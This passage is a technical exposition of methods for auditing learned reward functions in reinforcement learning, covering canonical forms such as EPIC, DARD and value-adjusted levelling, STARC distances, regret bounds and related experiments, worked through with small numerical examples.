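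Their own canonical form, value-adjusted levelling, removes both kinds of harmless change. The auditor picks any policy π and keeps it fixed. V(s) is the value of state s under π, calculated with the reward that the auditor wants to convert. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ comes from the transition dynamics for action a in state s. The right-hand side does not depend on s′, so every possible outcome of an action gets the same canonical reward.

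Shaping adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to R(s, a, S′) and lowers the value of each state by its potential. The terms −V(s) and γV(S′) therefore change by Φ(s) and −γΦ(S′), and the three changes cancel for each S′. Next-state redistribution does not change the canonical form because it preserves each action's average reward and each state's value under π. Skalse and colleagues prove the converse, that two rewards with the same canonical form differ only by shaping and redistribution.

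In the two-state example, let π choose each action half of the time. The values are:

| State | Intended reward | Shaped reward | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Y | 1 | −3 | 1.75 |

Under the shaped reward, the canonical reward for moving from X to Y is 3 − 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5. The intended and shaped rewards both become 0.5 for moves that end in Y and −0.5 for moves that end in X. The one-way bonus becomes −1.625 for X to X, 1.625 for X to Y, 0.125 for Y to Y and −0.125 for Y to X. EPIC gave the same values.

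EPIC is a form of value adjustment that takes its values from an imaginary environment and skips the averaging over next states. In that environment, every action leads to a state drawn at random from EPIC's state distribution, and the policy draws its actions from EPIC's action distribution. The value of a state is then the average reward for leaving it plus a constant, which is the potential that EPIC uses. In the two-state example, a random action does lead to a random state, and each action has only one outcome, so the two methods agree.

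Skalse and colleagues note that the values in their formula don't have to come from the real environment. An auditor could use a separate environment and policy designed to make the values easy to calculate. But the average over next states has to use the dynamics of the environment that the audit is about.

When the values come from the real environment, value-adjusted levelling outputs the advantage, which is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. With the random policy, the two canonical rewards for leaving each state add up to zero, since one action is better than average by as much as the other is worse.

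A different policy gives a different canonical form. If π always stays in its current state, the intended and shaped rewards both become 2 for moving from X to Y, −2 for moving from Y to X, and 0 for staying. The one-way bonus gives 5, −2 and 0 for the same transitions. The previous section used these pairs of numbers to decide whether two rewards rank all policies the same way. The auditor can use any fixed policy but has to use the same one for both rewards.

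Value-adjusted levelling needs more information than EPIC does. The auditor must know the transition dynamics or be able to sample from them, and must also have the value function of π, which can only be estimated in large tasks.

### Harmless changes as directions

With finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state, so it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Adding together two changes made by shaping, redistribution or both, or multiplying one by any number, gives another change of this kind. As Skalse and colleagues explain, these changes therefore form a linear subspace, like a line or plane through the origin. Adding each of them separately to a reward R gives a parallel copy of the subspace that passes through R, and every reward in that copy ranks policies the same way R does.

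A canonical form in their sense is a linear function that maps each of these sheets to a single point. Positive scaling isn't part of the subspace, since it multiplies the reward rather than adding to it. The canonical form of 100 times a reward is 100 times its canonical form, so the auditor has to remove the factor separately before measuring a distance.

Shaping and redistribution account for most of the dimensions of the reward space. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward function has |S| × |A| × |S| numbers, and only |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions remain after removing both. For 100 states and 5 actions, that is 400 out of 50,000. Redistribution accounts for 49,500 of the lost dimensions and shaping for only 100, so EPIC, which removes shaping but not redistribution, leaves 49,900. Many of those concern transitions that never happen in the environment, where any reward is harmless. In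 the two-state example, 2 of the 8 dimensions remain, which is why two numbers were enough to compare rewards there.

Because canonicalisation is linear, the canonical form of a sum is the sum of the canonical forms. A bonus added to a reward is therefore harmless exactly when its own canonical form is zero everywhere. For the one-way bonus (3 for moving from X to Y and 0 otherwise), value-adjusted levelling with the random policy gives −1.125, 1.125, −0.375 and 0.375, so the bonus fails this test. The test also classifies next-state redistribution as harmless, which the two-step routes test does not.

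DARD is also linear, but it removes too much. In the fork example, subtracting reward B from reward A leaves 1 for moving from X to Z, 2 for staying in Y and −2 for staying in Z. That difference is far from harmless, but DARD reduces it to zero on every possible move.

### The minimal form

Each sheet contains infinitely many equivalent rewards that could represent it. An obvious choice is the one closest to the origin, which has the smallest values overall. An auditor finds it by orthogonal projection, splitting the reward into a part inside the harmless subspace and a part at right angles to it, then discarding the first part. Skalse and colleagues prove that this gives a valid canonical form, and that for a weighted L2 norm (the square root of a weighted sum of squares) the smallest representative always exists and is unique. They don't guarantee existence or uniqueness for other norms.

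Jenner and colleagues developed a version that removes only shaping, using an analogy with calculus in which the shaping term is the gradient of the potential. The part of a reward at right angles to all shaping is its "divergence-free" part. If all moves have equal weight, a reward is divergence-free when, at every state, the rewards on moves out of the state add up to γ times the rewards on moves into it. Solving these equations, one per state, gives the potential whose shaping term is removed. This potential is unique if γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop. The resulting reward is unique even when the potential is not.

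For the intended reward in the two-state example, the potential to remove is −1.2 for X and −0.8 for Y. Removing it leaves rewards of −0.6 for X to X, 0.2 for X to Y, 0.6 for Y to Y and −0.2 for Y to X. The rewards on moves out of X add up to −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. Those on moves into X add up to −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8, and half of that is −0.4, so the condition holds. The shaped reward has a different potential, but removing it leaves the same four rewards.

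| Move | Levelled, random policy: intended and shaped | Levelled, random policy: one-way bonus | Minimal form: intended and shaped | Minimal form: one-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | −0.5 | −1.625 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| X to Y | 0.5 | 1.625 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Y to Y | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Y to X | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The sum of the squared rewards is 26 for the shaped reward, 2 for the intended one, 1 after levelling and 0.8 in the minimal form. The two canonical forms look different but give the same comparisons between policies. For an agent that starts in X, going to Y and staying there gives a return 2 higher than remaining in X under both forms of the intended reward, and 5 higher under both forms of the one-way bonus.

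The version by Jenner and colleagues avoids the main complaints about EPIC and DARD because it uses only transitions that the designers consider possible, and its output is always a shaped version of its input. But it removes only shaping, while the projection by Skalse and colleagues removes both shaping and next-state redistribution. Minimal forms also give tighter regret bounds. To compute them, however, the auditor has to solve for the potentials of all the states together, while value-adjusted levelling needs only the values of one policy.

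### Making a learned reward readable

When designers have no intended reward to compare with, they have to inspect the learned reward directly, and shaping makes it harder to read. But they can replace it with whichever equivalent reward is easiest to read.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove shaping by searching over potentials. They represent the potential by a table or a small neural network and adjust it until the shaped reward scores well on a measure of simplicity. One measure favours sparse rewards, which are close to zero on most moves, by minimising the average absolute reward or a logarithmic variant. Another favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next. The method only needs to evaluate the learned reward, so it works with any training method. They leave the reward's scale unchanged because their plots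 can handle any scale.

In the two-state example, the shaped reward with the smallest total absolute value is −0.67 for staying in X, 0.67 for staying in Y and 0 for moving. These values make it easy to see that the agent should be in Y. For the one-way bonus, several versions tie for the smallest total. One is −2.5 for staying in X and 0.5 for leaving Y, which exposes the flaw because the agent should not be rewarded for leaving Y. Another is −2 for staying in X and 1 for moving from X to Y, which makes the flaw much harder to spot. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several simplified versions, partly because no single measure captures everything that makes a reward readable.

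They tested the method on a grid of 100 squares with a reward of 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping: one based on distance to the goal, one on the negative of that distance, and one random. In each case, the search recovered something close to the original. It also worked on a grid where the original reward favoured a particular path to the goal, even though that reward isn't sparse.

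The results were worse for rewards learned from data. Jenner and Gleave trained one model on computer-generated comparisons and another on demonstrations by an expert policy. After the search, the comparison model still looked very noisy, though the goal square tended to stand out slightly more. The demonstration model was even further from the intended reward. Since the search could undo artificial shaping on the same grids, these results suggest the models had learned something other than a shaped version of the intended reward. Jenner and Gleave considered allowing more kinds of change, such as next-state redistribution, which might remove more of the noise. But the simplified reward might then have different optimal policies from the original if the dynamics changed.

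They also tried mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and plotted the reward over time as an expert drove. In one test, the comparisons used to learn the reward came from a reward with shaping added, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Simplifying the learned reward made the plots much easier to read, especially in that test, but some noise remained. When they simplified shaped copies of the intended reward in the same way, the noise disappeared completely, so the noise left in the learned reward is probably real error.

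A simplified reward that is easier to read can still mislead designers about training. Jenner and Gleave warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so an algorithm may learn different policies from the original and simplified rewards even though both have the same optimal policies.

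## From a distance between rewards to a bound on loss

Two rewards with the same canonical form rank policies the same way, but a learned reward will almost never match the intended one exactly. The auditor therefore needs to measure the distance between their canonical forms and convert that distance into a bound on regret.

### Taking out the scale

A canonical form keeps the scale of the reward it came from, so the number has to ignore scale. One way to do this uses the Pearson correlation, ρ, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if one list rises in exact proportion to the other, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Multiplying a list by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference. Gleave and colleagues turn the correlation into the Pearson distance:

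D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The Pearson distance between two lists is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. The EPIC distance between two rewards is the Pearson distance between their canonical forms over a coverage distribution. This distribution consists of the transitions the auditor chooses for the comparison and a probability for each.

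In the two-state example, assume the four moves are equally likely. The intended rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and they differ from it by −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The shaped rewards are 0, 3, −1 and −4. Their average is −0.5, and they differ from it by 0.5, 3.5, −0.5 and −3.5. Multiplying the differences in pairs and adding the products gives 3. The squared differences sum to 1 for the intended rewards and 25 for the shaped ones, so ρ is 3/√(1 × 25) = 0.6, and the distance is √((1 − 0.6)/2) = √0.2, or about 0.447. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

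| Distance from the intended reward | Shaped reward (harmless) | One-way bonus (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson distance on the raw rewards | 0.447 | 0.345 |
| Pearson distance on EPIC's canonical forms | 0 | 0.347 |

When distance is computed on the raw rewards, the reward with the harmful bonus is closer to the intended reward than the harmlessly shaped one is. Canonicalisation corrects this by reducing the shaped reward's distance to exactly 0, while the bonus reward's distance stays about the same.

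The other way to remove scale is to divide each canonical form by its norm, so that both have size 1, and then measure the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance is half the L2 distance between these normalized forms, provided the auditor uses the same probabilities for the canonical form and for the comparison. Under that condition, the canonical forms average zero, so their correlation ρ is the cosine of the angle between them as vectors. In the example, ρ is 0.76 and the angle is 41 degrees. Two vectors of length 1 at that angle are 0.69 apart, and half of that is the EPIC distance, 0.347.

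### EPIC's regret bound

Suppose R is the intended reward, R̂ is the learned one, and an agent follows the policy that is optimal under R̂. Gleave and colleagues prove that the agent's regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ (1 − γ)⁻¹ × D(R, R̂)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the L2 norm of the intended reward, which puts the bound into units of reward. The factor (1 − γ)⁻¹ is there because errors add up over time. It is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

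K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the agent will do. At any time step, the optimal policies for R and R̂ each have some probability of making a given transition. K times the transition's probability under the coverage distribution must be at least as large as both of these probabilities. In the example, the coverage distribution gives the move from Y to Y a probability of 1/4, and a policy that stays in Y makes that move with probability 1, so K is 4. If an optimal policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and there is no bound.

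For the one-way bonus, ‖R‖₂ is 0.71 if we take it as the root mean square of the intended reward over the four moves. The bound is then 16 × 4 × 0.71 × 2 × 0.347, or about 31. The true regret is 1.33 from Y and 0.67 from X, and no policy in this environment can lose more than 2. The bound is informative only when it is below 2, which requires a distance below about 0.02.

The bound gets looser in larger environments. With 100 states, 5 actions and equal coverage of every combination of state, action and next state, K can be as high as 100 × 5 × 100 = 50,000. If γ is 0.9, the bound then allows a regret of 8,000‖R‖₂ at an EPIC distance of 0.001, although a policy that earns ‖R‖₂ on every step collects a discounted total of only 10‖R‖₂. Leaving out impossible transitions tightens the bound. If each action leads to one known state, only 500 transitions are possible, and covering just those lowers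 the allowed regret to 80‖R‖₂.

An auditor is therefore unlikely to get a useful figure from the formula. It is still useful because it implies that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments nobody has tested. This holds because the EPIC distance doesn't depend on the transition dynamics, and equal coverage of every combination keeps K below a known limit whatever the dynamics are. For continuous states, Gleave and colleagues prove a similar bound that replaces K with a measure of how far apart the two distributions of transitions are, assuming that rewards don't change too abruptly.

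They show why this matters with two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a grid of nine squares. If the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so an auditor who trained a policy on each would see no difference. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a penalty of 1 to keep away from squares with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even when the auditor calculates it for an agent that never slips.

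The distance also predicted results in their maze experiment. Measured on steps from a mixture of random and expert movement, the regression reward was 0.026 from the intended reward and the comparison reward was 0.057 away. The two rewards learned from demonstrations were 0.40 and 0.89 away. The researchers then moved the wall and trained new policies on the same rewards. Policies trained on the regression and comparison rewards scored −6.3 and −5.0, about as good as the −6.6 from the intended reward, and the other two scored −22.7 and −29.0. The distance was less informative for comparing the two bad rewards, since one was more than twice as far away as the other but not nearly twice as harmful.

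### Soundness and completeness

Gleave and colleagues stated EPIC's bound for optimal policies. Training often stops short of the optimum, so Skalse and colleagues define regret more broadly. Suppose policy π₂ replaces policy π₁ because π₂'s return under R̂ is at least as high as π₁'s. The regret is the drop in intended return, J(π₁) − J(π₂), divided by the difference between the best and worst possible intended returns, max J − min J. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all such pairs of policies.

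Under the one-way bonus, an agent that starts in Y gets a return of 2 by staying there. A policy that alternates with probability 3/4 and otherwise goes to X and stays there also returns 2, since 3/4 of 2.67 is 2, but its intended return is only 0.5. The best and worst intended returns are 2 and 0, so switching from the first policy to the second loses 75 per cent of that range. This is the worst case here, slightly worse than switching to the bonus's optimal policy, which loses 67 per cent.

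A distance d between rewards is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for every pair of rewards, worst-case regret is at most U × d, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair, worst-case regret is at least L × d, so a low worst-case regret guarantees a small distance. An unsound distance can make a dangerous reward look safe, while an incomplete one can raise false alarms by placing two rewards far apart even though they lead to almost the same behaviour.

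The paper's definitions move the range max J − min J to the other side of the inequality to avoid dividing by zero when a reward gives every policy the same return. They also require a complete distance to be zero between any two such rewards.

### Why STARC distances are sound

Skalse and colleagues call their family of distances STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. To compute one, the auditor:

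1. Converts each reward to a canonical form that removes both shaping and next-state redistribution, such as value-adjusted levelling.
2. Divides each canonical form by its norm, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measures the distance between the results with any norm, or with a measure that always stays within constant multiples of one, such as the angle between them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every distance built this way is sound and complete. For soundness, they first show that if two standardised rewards differ by at most δ on any transition, each policy's returns under the two differ by at most u = δ/(1 − γ). If π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under the learned reward, then π₁ can be better than π₂ by at most 2u under the standardised intended reward, because the learned reward may undervalue π₁ by up to u and overvalue π₂ by up to u.

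Multiplying that by the norm from step 2 converts it back to the scale of the original reward. But soundness is defined by loss relative to the range of returns, so the norm must be at most a constant multiple of that range. It is, because a STARC canonical form is zero everywhere if the reward gives all policies the same return. This makes the range itself a norm on canonical forms, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant multiples of each other.

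### Regret as an angle

The argument for completeness is easier to see as a picture. Each policy can be described by how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted, as in the proof that only three kinds of change are harmless. These counts are the coordinates of a point, and the points of all policies form a solid with flat sides. In the two-state example, with the agent starting in Y, this shape is a triangle. Its corners are the policies that stay in Y, alternate between the states, and move to X and stay there.

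Each reward defines the direction across this shape in which its return rises fastest. Policies with equal returns lie on lines at right angles to that direction. If the intended and learned rewards point the same way, their lines coincide, and moving along one changes neither return. If the directions differ, the intended return can fall along a line of equal learned return, as in the switch above, where the learned return stayed at 2 and the intended return went from 2 to 0.5. The wider the angle between the two directions, the faster the intended return falls.

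Skalse and colleagues use this to prove the lower bound. The set of achievable behaviours always contains a small ball. At least one line of equal learned return passes through the ball's centre, and the policies at the two points where the line meets the ball's surface differ in intended return by an amount that grows with the angle between the two rewards. So two rewards at a wide angle must have a high worst-case regret.

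The relevant angle is between the rewards after projecting them onto the flat space that contains the achievable behaviours. Shaping and redistribution are at right angles to that space, so the projection removes them. In the example, the projections are the minimal forms in the table at the end of the last section, and those of the intended reward and the one-way bonus are 44 degrees apart. Value-adjusted levelling with the random policy gave slightly different canonical forms, 41 degrees apart.

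In principle, an auditor's choice of STARC distance matters little, because any two distances d₁ and d₂ that are both sound and complete are equivalent up to constants. Since d₁ is complete, L₁ × d₁ is at most the worst-case regret for some positive constant L₁. Since d₂ is sound, the worst-case regret is at most U₂ × d₂ for some positive constant U₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and swapping the two distances gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody can improve on STARC distances without giving up some of their properties.

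The constants, though, depend on the environment, and the proofs show only that they exist. If the agent in the example starts in X instead of Y, the distance between the two rewards stays the same but the worst-case regret halves to 37.5 per cent. An auditor therefore can't treat a STARC distance of 0.1 as a loss of 10 per cent, or assume that it implies the same loss in every task.

### How EPIC can bound regret and still be unsound

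Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. They also extend EPIC's regret bound from optimal policies to any change of policy that does not lower the return under the learned reward. These results are consistent because EPIC's bound is a multiple of ‖R‖₂, which measures the size of the reward values, whereas soundness requires a bound that is a multiple of the range of returns that policies can achieve.

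Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step, and a fair coin decides whether the next state is Heads or Tails. The intended reward is 1 for the left button and −1 for the right, plus 100 for Heads or minus 100 for Tails. The agent can't influence the coin, and the coin's contribution to the reward averages zero. The learned reward is the same except that it swaps the values of the buttons.

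An agent trained on the learned reward always presses the wrong button. With a discount factor of 0.5, its expected return is −2, the worst possible, instead of 2, so it loses 100 per cent of the range of possible returns. But the coin accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance between them is only 0.01.

EPIC's bound still holds. If the agent starts in a known state and the coverage distribution gives every combination of state, button and outcome the same probability, K is 4. The bound is then 16 × 4 × 100 × 2 × 0.01 = 128, well above the true loss of 4. Raising the coin's value from 100 to 1,000 would cut the distance to 0.001 and multiply ‖R‖₂ by ten, leaving the bound at 128. The distance can therefore be arbitrarily small while the agent still does as badly as possible.

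Value-adjusted levelling averages over the coin before comparing the rewards, which leaves 1 and −1 for the intended reward and −1 and 1 for the learned one. These are opposites, so their STARC distance is the largest possible.

Skalse and colleagues argue that loss should be measured against the range, because a loss of 4 matters a great deal if 4 is the most that could be lost, however large the numbers in the reward function are. An auditor who knows the environment should agree. EPIC's measure doesn't require knowing the environment, but an auditor who uses it should check whether large parts of the reward come from things the agent can't control.

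EPIC isn't complete either, since it can separate two rewards that rank policies the same way in every environment, as described in the last section. DARD fails in similar ways. Skalse and colleagues describe three states in a loop, where every action leads to the next state, so all policies are equivalent. But DARD's last term includes impossible moves, so the distance between two rewards that differ only on those moves can be nonzero. In the earlier fork example, the DARD distance between the two rewards is zero if the auditor measures it on possible moves, yet using one in place of the other loses the whole range.

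### Lower bounds in one environment and in all of them

Gleave and colleagues note that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. In their example, the next state is random and doesn't depend on the agent's action. If the rewards depend only on the states, every policy has the same expected return, so regret is zero however different the rewards are.

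This is compatible with the completeness of STARC because the two claims concern different kinds of distance. Gleave and colleagues consider a distance that gives each pair of rewards a single number for all environments. A STARC distance uses the transition dynamics, so the same pair can get different numbers in different environments. In the random environment, no action is better than any other, so value-adjusted levelling turns both rewards into zero, and the distance between them is zero, as completeness requires.

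An auditor therefore has to choose between EPIC and a STARC distance. EPIC gives one number that bounds regret even in environments the designers have not seen, but it produces false alarms and the bound is loose. A STARC distance gives a bound that is tight up to constants, but only for the environment it was calculated for.

### How closely the distances track regret

Soundness and completeness allow large constants in the bounds, so Skalse and colleagues also tested how well the distances work on average. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, where each action could lead to only some of the states. They drew pairs of random rewards and applied scaling, constant shifts and shaping to some of them. Pairs of random rewards are nearly all about the same distance apart, so they also moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 steps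 to get close pairs as well as distant ones.

This produced 49,152 pairs of rewards. For each pair, they calculated 223 pseudometrics, which are distances that can be zero between different rewards. One of the 223 was the regret itself. The others combined six canonicalisation options, including no canonicalisation, with various norms for dividing the rewards and for measuring distance. The table gives the correlation between some of these pseudometrics and regret.

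| Canonical form | L2 norm for both steps | L1 norm for both steps | Best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| Minimal form, removing shaping only | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| Value adjustment without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

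With the L2 norm, which the original versions of EPIC and DARD use, value-adjusted levelling clearly performed best. It also beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Its results depended less on the choice of norms, ranging from 0.71 to 0.87 as long as the researchers divided by some norm, while EPIC's ranged from 0.05 to 0.83.

Removing scale mattered most. Without the division, no distance had a correlation above 0.34, and the correlation for value-adjusted levelling fell to 0.17 or less.

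The best result, 0.876, came from a version that doesn't remove next-state redistribution. It did this well only with norms that weight each transition by its probability, so that impossible transitions are ignored and unlikely ones count for little. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting may have much the same effect as removing redistribution. For an auditor who can't average over next states, a weighted norm looks like a reasonable substitute.

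This experiment measured regret only for optimal policies. For each pair of rewards, regret was the loss from optimizing one reward and evaluating the resulting policy under the other, as a share of the range, averaged over both directions. The experiment did not measure the worst case over all pairs of policies, which is what the theorems concern. The rewards were also random numbers, while the errors of a trained reward model tend to follow patterns, such as being worst where data are scarce. The results are good evidence for removing scale and harmless changes before comparing rewards, but weaker evidence about which distance would work best on a learned reward.

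### When nobody can write the intended reward down

Computing any of these distances requires two reward functions, and the auditor often has only the learned one. The triangle inequality helps here. For any pseudometric, the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

Gleave and colleagues apply the triangle inequality to an intended reward that is hard to evaluate, perhaps because each value takes a person's time. The auditor builds a proxy reward once, within some small distance ε of the intended one. Any learned reward is then at most ε further from the intended reward than it is from the proxy. If ε is 0.05 and a learned reward is 0.10 from the proxy, it is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the intended reward. The weak point is ε, which someone has to establish by comparing the proxy with the intended reward. Training the proxy on more human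 data doesn't by itself give a value for ε.

Without any proxy, an auditor can look for clusters among independently learned rewards. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because models can agree by sharing errors. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, then by the triangle inequality at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the intended reward, even if the intended reward is unknown. Gleave and colleagues also suggest that examining one model closely could justify trusting the models near it. If an auditor could establish that one model is within 0.05 of the intended reward, every model within 0.1 of that one would be within 0.15 of the intended reward.

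The remaining option is to compare the learned reward's rankings with people's, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives the example of a car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth possibility is a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of driving safely and a 10 per cent chance of crashing, which has an expected return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward and people agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

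Positive scaling doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does shaping if the comparisons meet the conditions given earlier. But the coefficient counts every wrong pair equally, no matter how serious the error is. In the car example, the only wrong pair could lead to a crash.

A reward with a perfect coefficient can also be flawed. The earlier reward of 2.5 for moving from X to Y ranks staying in Y, alternating, and going to X for good in the same order as the intended reward, so its coefficient on those three policies is 1. But it gives alternating the same return as a policy that stays in Y for good with probability 5/6 and otherwise goes to X for good. Under the intended reward, switching from that policy to alternating loses half the range of returns.

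*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* suggests getting a varied set of trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small grid world where an agent must find food and water, the coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated closely with those from 1,200, though a larger task may need many more than 12.

Two small studies suggest the coefficient helps people who design rewards. In the grid world, 11 practitioners choosing between pairs of rewards picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent with it. The "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure, so it was more reliable than a person's would be. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* set a harder task, in which 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft in a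 simulator. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. With six people in one group and five in the other, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The evidence is less encouraging on whether the coefficient can predict the outcome of training. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to screen rewards for a racing game, with preferences supplied by a model that interprets images and text. The paper notes that no theory guarantees that a better-aligned reward produces agents the same model will prefer. In tests on subsets of 400 preferences, the coefficient needed about 100 preferences to predict the model's verdict on trained agents clearly better than guessing. The researchers concluded that the screening had probably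 contributed little to their results.

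## Auditing when the transition dynamics are unknown

EPIC gives a single distance that applies to every possible environment, so an auditor can use it without knowing the transition dynamics. But computing it requires evaluating the learned reward on transitions the agent can never make, where the reward's output is arbitrary. By using the dynamics, DARD avoids most of these transitions and value-adjusted levelling avoids all of them. Both can therefore miss errors that start to matter when the dynamics change.

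### An error on an impossible move

Suppose that in the two-state example the agent can no longer leave Y. The remaining moves are X to X, X to Y and Y to Y. A learned reward matches the intended one on all three, but gives 10 instead of 0 for the impossible move from Y to X because the training data contained no such move. Every policy has the same return under both rewards, so training on the learned reward does not lead to a worse policy.

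EPIC's canonical form uses the 10 anyway. If both states are equally likely in its averages, the average reward for leaving Y is 5.5 under the learned reward and 0.5 under the intended one. The average over all moves is 3 instead of 0.5. These averages change the canonical reward of every move:

| Move | EPIC, intended | EPIC, learned | DARD, intended | DARD, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | −0.5 | −1.75 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
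| X to Y | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to Y | 0.5 | −3.25 | 0 | 0 |

Over the three possible moves, the correlation between the two EPIC columns is about 0.23, so the EPIC distance is 0.62. In the original environment, the EPIC distance between the harmful one-way bonus and the intended reward was only 0.35.

DARD gives a distance of 0.15 because its last term still includes the jump from Y to X when converting the reward for the move from X to X. Value-adjusted levelling uses only possible moves, so it gives a distance of exactly 0.

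Now suppose the designers deploy the agent somewhere it can leave Y. An agent trained there on the learned reward alternates between the two states to collect the reward of 10 every second step. Its intended return is 1.33 from X and 0.67 from Y, although a return of 2 is possible from either state. The distance of 0 was correct for the old environment but did not reveal this problem in the new one.

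The choice therefore depends on which impossible moves could become possible. A locked door may be open next month, but a household robot will never be able to teleport. Wulfe and colleagues argue that in many physical settings the dynamics will not change much between training and deployment. An auditor who can list the likely changes can still use the dynamics by repeating the comparison for each version of the environment. When the agent can leave Y, value-adjusted levelling gives a distance of 0.80 between the two rewards on EPIC's scale from 0 to 1.

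### How the distances did on trained reward models

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on reward models in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal while avoiding balls that move randomly. EPIC samples pairs of states at random, so between the two states every ball jumps to an unrelated position and speed. In Reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target, and a random pair of states can rearrange all its joints in a single step.

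They compared the intended reward with five others:

- a shaped copy, with a potential based on the distance to the goal
- a noisy copy, which equals the shaped copy on possible moves and returns random noise on impossible ones
- a regression model, which is a neural network fitted to the shaped reward's value at each step
- a shuffled regression model, trained on random combinations of states, actions and next states like the ones EPIC uses
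- a comparison model, fitted to pairs of trajectories that a program had ranked by their intended return

The researchers measured the distances on transitions from a random policy and from an expert policy. They also trained a policy on each reward and scored it by the intended reward. They ran the whole procedure with five random seeds. The table gives the average results for random actions.

| Reward | Bouncing Balls: DARD | EPIC | Policy's return | Reacher: DARD | EPIC | Policy's return |
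|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noisy copy | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparison | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, a policy trained on the regression model performed as well as one trained on the shaped copy. The regression model's distance from the intended reward is 0.028 under DARD but 0.690 under EPIC, close to the 0.71 that indicates no correlation. Without canonicalisation the distance is 0.642, so EPIC's averaging made the comparison slightly worse.

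The noisy copy shows that impossible moves can cause a distance this large without any other error. The shuffled regression model supports this, because its EPIC distance falls to 0.014 once the training data include such moves. Designers could add impossible moves to the training data as a remedy if they can label them. A program can do that, but a person would struggle to rate a move such as a robot teleporting.

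In Reacher, EPIC puts the comparison model closer to the intended reward than the regression model, although the comparison model's policy scored 32.8 and the regression model's scored 82.3. DARD ranks them correctly, but its distances are close, at 0.064 for the comparison model and 0.050 for the regression model, even though only the regression model worked in training. An auditor could have used DARD to choose between the two models but would have had trouble setting a threshold for an acceptable one.

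The experimental design favoured DARD in some ways. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers gave the reward models input features designed to go wrong on impossible moves, such as the squared change in each ball's position. In Reacher, they added a reward for reaching the goal and lengthened the time step so that neighbouring moves had clearly different rewards. However, the Reacher models received the plain state, action and next state, and the regression model's EPIC distance was still nearly seven times that of the shuffled model.

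Another test used 128 random rewards for Reacher, with a policy trained on each. Rewards at a small DARD distance generally produced policies with a high intended return. Some rewards at a small distance produced policies with a low return. These tended to give a lot for reaching the goal and little for getting closer, so the agent learned slowly. In earlier experiments, such policies did well with more training, so the low returns were probably not due to errors in the rewards.

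### Using a learned model of the dynamics

DARD needs a transition model to draw next states from, and an auditor who doesn't know the dynamics has to fit one to data. Wulfe and colleagues did this with neural networks trained on random movement. The network for Bouncing Balls predicted each ball's change in position separately, while the one for Reacher predicted the change in the whole state.

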